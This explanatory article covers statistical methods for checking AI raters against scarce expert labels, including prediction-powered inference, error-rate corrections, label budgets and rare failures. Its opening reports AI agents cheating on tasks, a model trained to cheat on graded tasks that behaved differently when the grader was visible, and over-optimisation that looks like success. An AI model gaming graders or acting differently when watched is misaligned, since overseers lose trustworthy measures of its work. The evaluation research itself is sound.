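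Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, expects developers to make AI safe much as engineers made flying safe, by testing, monitoring and fixing one problem at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes this view and counters that people who obey while they are weak and closely watched may stop once they are powerful, and that AI might do the same.

Some recent evidence supports Decker. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other companies' models had rates of 10 per cent or more, so developers can apparently do a good deal to reduce cheating. But Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times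 a day.

Cheating may also spread less than Christiano fears. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that were easy to cheat on. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

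Decker's approach works only if developers notice each problem. Over-optimisation is harder to notice than an air crash, because it looks like success to anyone who sees only the rater's scores. Liu and colleagues found out what their policies were doing by reading the policies' answers.

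## How can the AI rater be checked with few expert labels?

Suppose an AI rater has judged 20,000 of a policy's outputs acceptable or unacceptable, and experts have judged 200 of them, chosen at random. The developer wants to know what share of all the outputs the experts would accept. The AI rater's estimate may be badly off because of its biases. The experts' estimate is unbiased, since they set the standard, but with only 200 labels its margin of error is about seven percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Several methods combine the two sets of labels.

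### Correcting the average

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the checked outputs to correct the AI rater's average:

estimate = average AI score on unchecked outputs + average of (expert score − AI score) on checked outputs

Suppose the AI rater accepts 60 per cent of the 19,800 outputs that no expert has seen. Of the 200 outputs that experts have checked, it accepts 122 and the experts accept 106, so its acceptance rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 from 60 gives an estimate of 52 per cent for the experts' acceptance rate. The experts' labels alone would give 53 per cent. The corrected estimate is a point lower because the AI rater accepts 61 per cent of the checked outputs and only 60 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the checked outputs are slightly better than average.

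The variance of the estimate, whose square root is its typical error, is

var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

where f is the AI score, Y the expert score, N the number of unchecked outputs and n the number of checked ones. With N this large, the left-hand term almost vanishes. What remains depends on how much the gap between expert and AI varies from one output to the next.

If yes-or-no labels split evenly, a single expert label has a variance of 0.25, and the average of 200 labels has a variance of 0.25/200, or 0.00125. If the AI rater agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time and errs equally often in each direction, the difference between their labels, Y − f, has a variance of 0.1. The combined estimate then has a variance of about 0.0005, which would take about 490 expert labels to match without the AI rater. At 70 per cent agreement, the variance of Y − f is 0.3 and that of the combined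 estimate is 0.0015, which is worse than using the 200 expert labels alone.

A weight, λ, repairs this. The developer multiplies every AI score in the formula by λ, so that λ = 0 ignores the AI rater and λ = 1 gives the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI rater is biased. The best choice is

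λ = cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × var(f))

In this example it is about 0.8 at 90 per cent agreement and 0.4 at 70 per cent. The table shows, to the nearest five, how many expert labels alone would be as informative as the 200 labels and the AI scores together.

| Agreement with experts | Without a weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 490 | 545 |
| 80% | 245 | 310 |
| 70% | 165 | 240 |
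| 66% | 145 | 225 |

The last row is the agreement rate of OpenAI's grader for professional work. A rater with that agreement rate adds little to the human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between AI and human scores. At 0.4, the AI scores make the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. With evenly split labels, reaching that threshold requires about 82 per cent agreement.

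A developer can also start from the precision it needs and work out how many expert labels that requires. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this problem. By the formula above, a margin of three points requires about 1,070 expert labels without an AI rater, or about 400 with one that agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time. These margins assume that the developer fixes the number of checks in advance. A developer who checks outputs one by one and stops when the result looks good needs wider intervals, such as those in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

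Real AI judges can be too weak to help. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using two OpenAI models as judges. They kept the human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of chatbots. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 35 to 44 points wide without a weight and 27 to 30 points wide with one. By the standard formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points.

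### Using the rater's error rates

A different correction comes from medical testing, where researchers have long estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the share of outputs the AI rater accepts, q1 the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and q0 the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. Then

true share = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. This judge would accept 30 per cent of outputs if none were acceptable and 90 per cent if all were. If it accepts 60 per cent, halfway between the two, the true share of acceptable outputs is 50 per cent. Without the correction, the judge's acceptance rate is too high for any model whose true share is below 75 per cent and too low for any model above it.

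In practice, the developer estimates q0 and q1 from the checked outputs and must assume they also hold for the unchecked ones. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the average gap between expert and AI ratings is the same in both groups. The table applies both corrections to three sets of unchecked outputs. In each case, half of the checked outputs were acceptable and the judge had the error rates above.

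| Unchecked outputs | True share | AI rater accepts | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the checked ones | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| More of them acceptable | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Bad ones harder to spot, so the rater accepts half of them | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because, as the middle row shows, a developer can reuse old expert labels on a model that has become better or worse, provided the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate.

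Over-optimisation during training lowers q0, which makes the case in the bottom row more likely. Both corrections then overestimate the policy's quality, and only new expert labels on its current outputs would reveal the error.

An AI rater's error rate can also change with which models it is comparing. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini recognised 74 per cent of the cases in which people preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4, but only 44 per cent of those in which they preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude. Each figure comes from a few dozen votes, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

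The error-rate correction is also less precise, because dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 magnifies every sampling error. In the same tests its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. Lee and colleagues worked out when the method beats using the same human labels to rate the outputs directly. A judge that is equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable outputs has to be right at least 85 per cent of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are acceptable. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

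A developer can sometimes rank models correctly without any expert labels. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, a model with more acceptable outputs will get more approvals, even if those error rates are unknown. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) proved that this works for two-level scores but not for scores with three or more levels, because different patterns of error can then explain the same AI scores but imply different rankings. GPT-4o mini's changing error rates suggest that assuming equal error rates across models is a strong assumption even for two-level scores.

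### The better the model, the less the judge helps

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on any such correction. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, AI scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many AI scores the developer collects.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no scores on randomly chosen items and to every unbiased method of estimating the model's average score. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are acceptable. The proof first shows that expert labels can become worth at most

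1/(1 − ρ²)

times as much, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. It then shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half under these conditions.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge misjudges 100 of the 1,000. The judge's 100 mistakes are the bad answers it misses plus the good answers it rejects. The model's 100 bad answers are the ones the judge misses plus the ones it catches. Both totals are 100 and both include the missed bad answers, so the judge must reject as many good answers as bad ones. Half of its rejections are therefore wrong, and if the judge were any less accurate, most of them would be.

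If this judge catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones, ρ² is 0.44, and 200 expert labels are worth at most 360. If it catches 50 and wrongly rejects 50, they are worth about 250. A judge that approved every answer would also agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time but would add nothing.

The earlier example, in which a rater with 90 per cent agreement made 200 labels as useful as 545, is consistent with the theorem. Only half of the outputs were acceptable, so the rater was far more accurate than the policy. As training improves the policy, the same agreement rate becomes less useful.

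In tests on multiple-choice exam questions, the gain was less than twofold except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the gain was sometimes close to twofold but never reached it. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found gains above 50 per cent. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the gain was still less than twofold when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

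Uncorrected scores from an AI judge can rank models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so it gives more accurate models lower scores.

The ceiling rises from two to four if the rater makes only half as many mistakes as the model. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised rater. An AI rater that imitates experts well could exceed the factor of two, but it would have to agree with them more often than the model satisfies them. That is hard when experts often disagree among themselves. The theorem also covers crowdworkers, whose labels have the same ceiling of two when they are less accurate than the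 model.

### Splitting the budget

The methods so far take the 200 expert labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how many a developer should buy. If the AI rater scores every output and experts check a random share of them, the best share is

√( (AI price / expert price) × E / (V − E) )

where V is the variance of the expert scores and E is the average squared difference between expert and AI scores. At one cent for an AI label and $9.17 for an expert comparison, with evenly split labels and 90 per cent agreement, the share is 2.7 per cent. That means 540 expert checks for 20,000 outputs, at a total cost of about $5,100. Matching the precision with experts alone would take about 1,300 labels and cost $11,900. Because of the square root, an AI rater that becomes 100 times cheaper reduces the best share of expert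 checks only tenfold. If E is about as large as V or larger, as it is at 70 per cent agreement, the formula recommends using only experts.

Developers can save more expert labels if some outputs are harder to judge than others. They should then make the chance of checking an output proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, so an output with four times the expected squared error gets checked twice as often. The most uncertain outputs always go to the expert.

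On chatbot comparisons, this approach reached a typical error of five points with about 40 per cent of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. The expensive rater was also an AI, a panel of ten judgements by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The researchers took the settings from comparisons of other chatbots, and the gains were smaller when they had to use the first 200 expensive labels to find the settings. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing the uncertain cases was barely better than choosing at random, partly because the AI rater estimated its own uncertainty poorly.

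Other recent methods try to get more from the labels a developer already has. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This stops a handful of odd labels from producing an absurd estimate. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent, roughly what 10 per cent more human labels would achieve. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately raised the reduction to about 30 per cent when labels were scarce, similar to the effect of 40 per cent more labels. The method introduces a small bias, which hardly matters with a few dozen labels, but more data may not remove it if the range is wrong.

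Simpler methods may provide much of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises developers to start by using AI scores to organise an ordinary human sample, and to add further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

### Rare, serious errors

All of these methods measure an average. If the AI rater accepted 60 per cent of outputs and a developer learns that experts would accept 52 per cent, the developer knows that the rater accepted many bad outputs, but not which ones. Training needs more than an average because it rewards each output according to its own score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* says AI ratings might replace human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but not in areas such as safety and mental health.

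An average can also look excellent while a rater makes a few dangerous mistakes. Suppose experts check 200 random outputs that the AI rater accepted and find no dangerous ones. If a share r of all accepted outputs is dangerous, the chance of finding none is

(1 − r)^200

At r = 1.5 per cent this is about 5 per cent, so a clean result rules out rates above 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. If the rater had accepted 12,000 outputs, as many as 180 could still be dangerous.

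A convenient approximation is that n checks without an error rule out rates above 3/n. The table assumes five minutes per check.

| Rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors found | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 25 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 |

If the experts find a single error along the way, the 3,000 checks become about 4,700.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem and can be misleading here. If the experts and the AI rater agree on all 200 outputs, the measured variance of Y − f (the expert's rating minus the AI rater's) is zero, so the formula gives a tiny margin of error, even though they may disagree on some of the other 19,800 outputs.

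*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while keeping the risk of approving an unsafe model to about 5 per cent. The method uses a small set of human labels to estimate the AI rater's error rates, then tests the model on a large set of the rater's labels, with a stricter pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The paper also gives a condition for when this works better than testing on the human labels alone.

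By Feng and colleagues' condition, a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of good outputs would help to show that a model with a 15 per cent failure rate is below a limit of 25 per cent. The same judge would not help if the model failed 2 per cent of the time and the limit were 5 per cent. Among 1,000 outputs, it would catch 18 of the 20 failures but raise 49 false alarms. Even with false alarms on only 1 per cent of good outputs, it would fall slightly short of the condition. They also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact methods like the one used above for zero errors in 200 checks.

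Experts also learn little from a random sample about how well the AI rater catches rare failures. If 1 per cent of outputs are dangerous, 200 random checks will turn up about two, too few to estimate a detection rate. Experts could instead write 50 dangerous answers, such as ones that recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and see how many the rater rejects. If it rejects all 50, it probably misses fewer than 6 per cent of answers like those. But experts can only write the kinds of dangerous answer they think of, and the model being trained may produce others.
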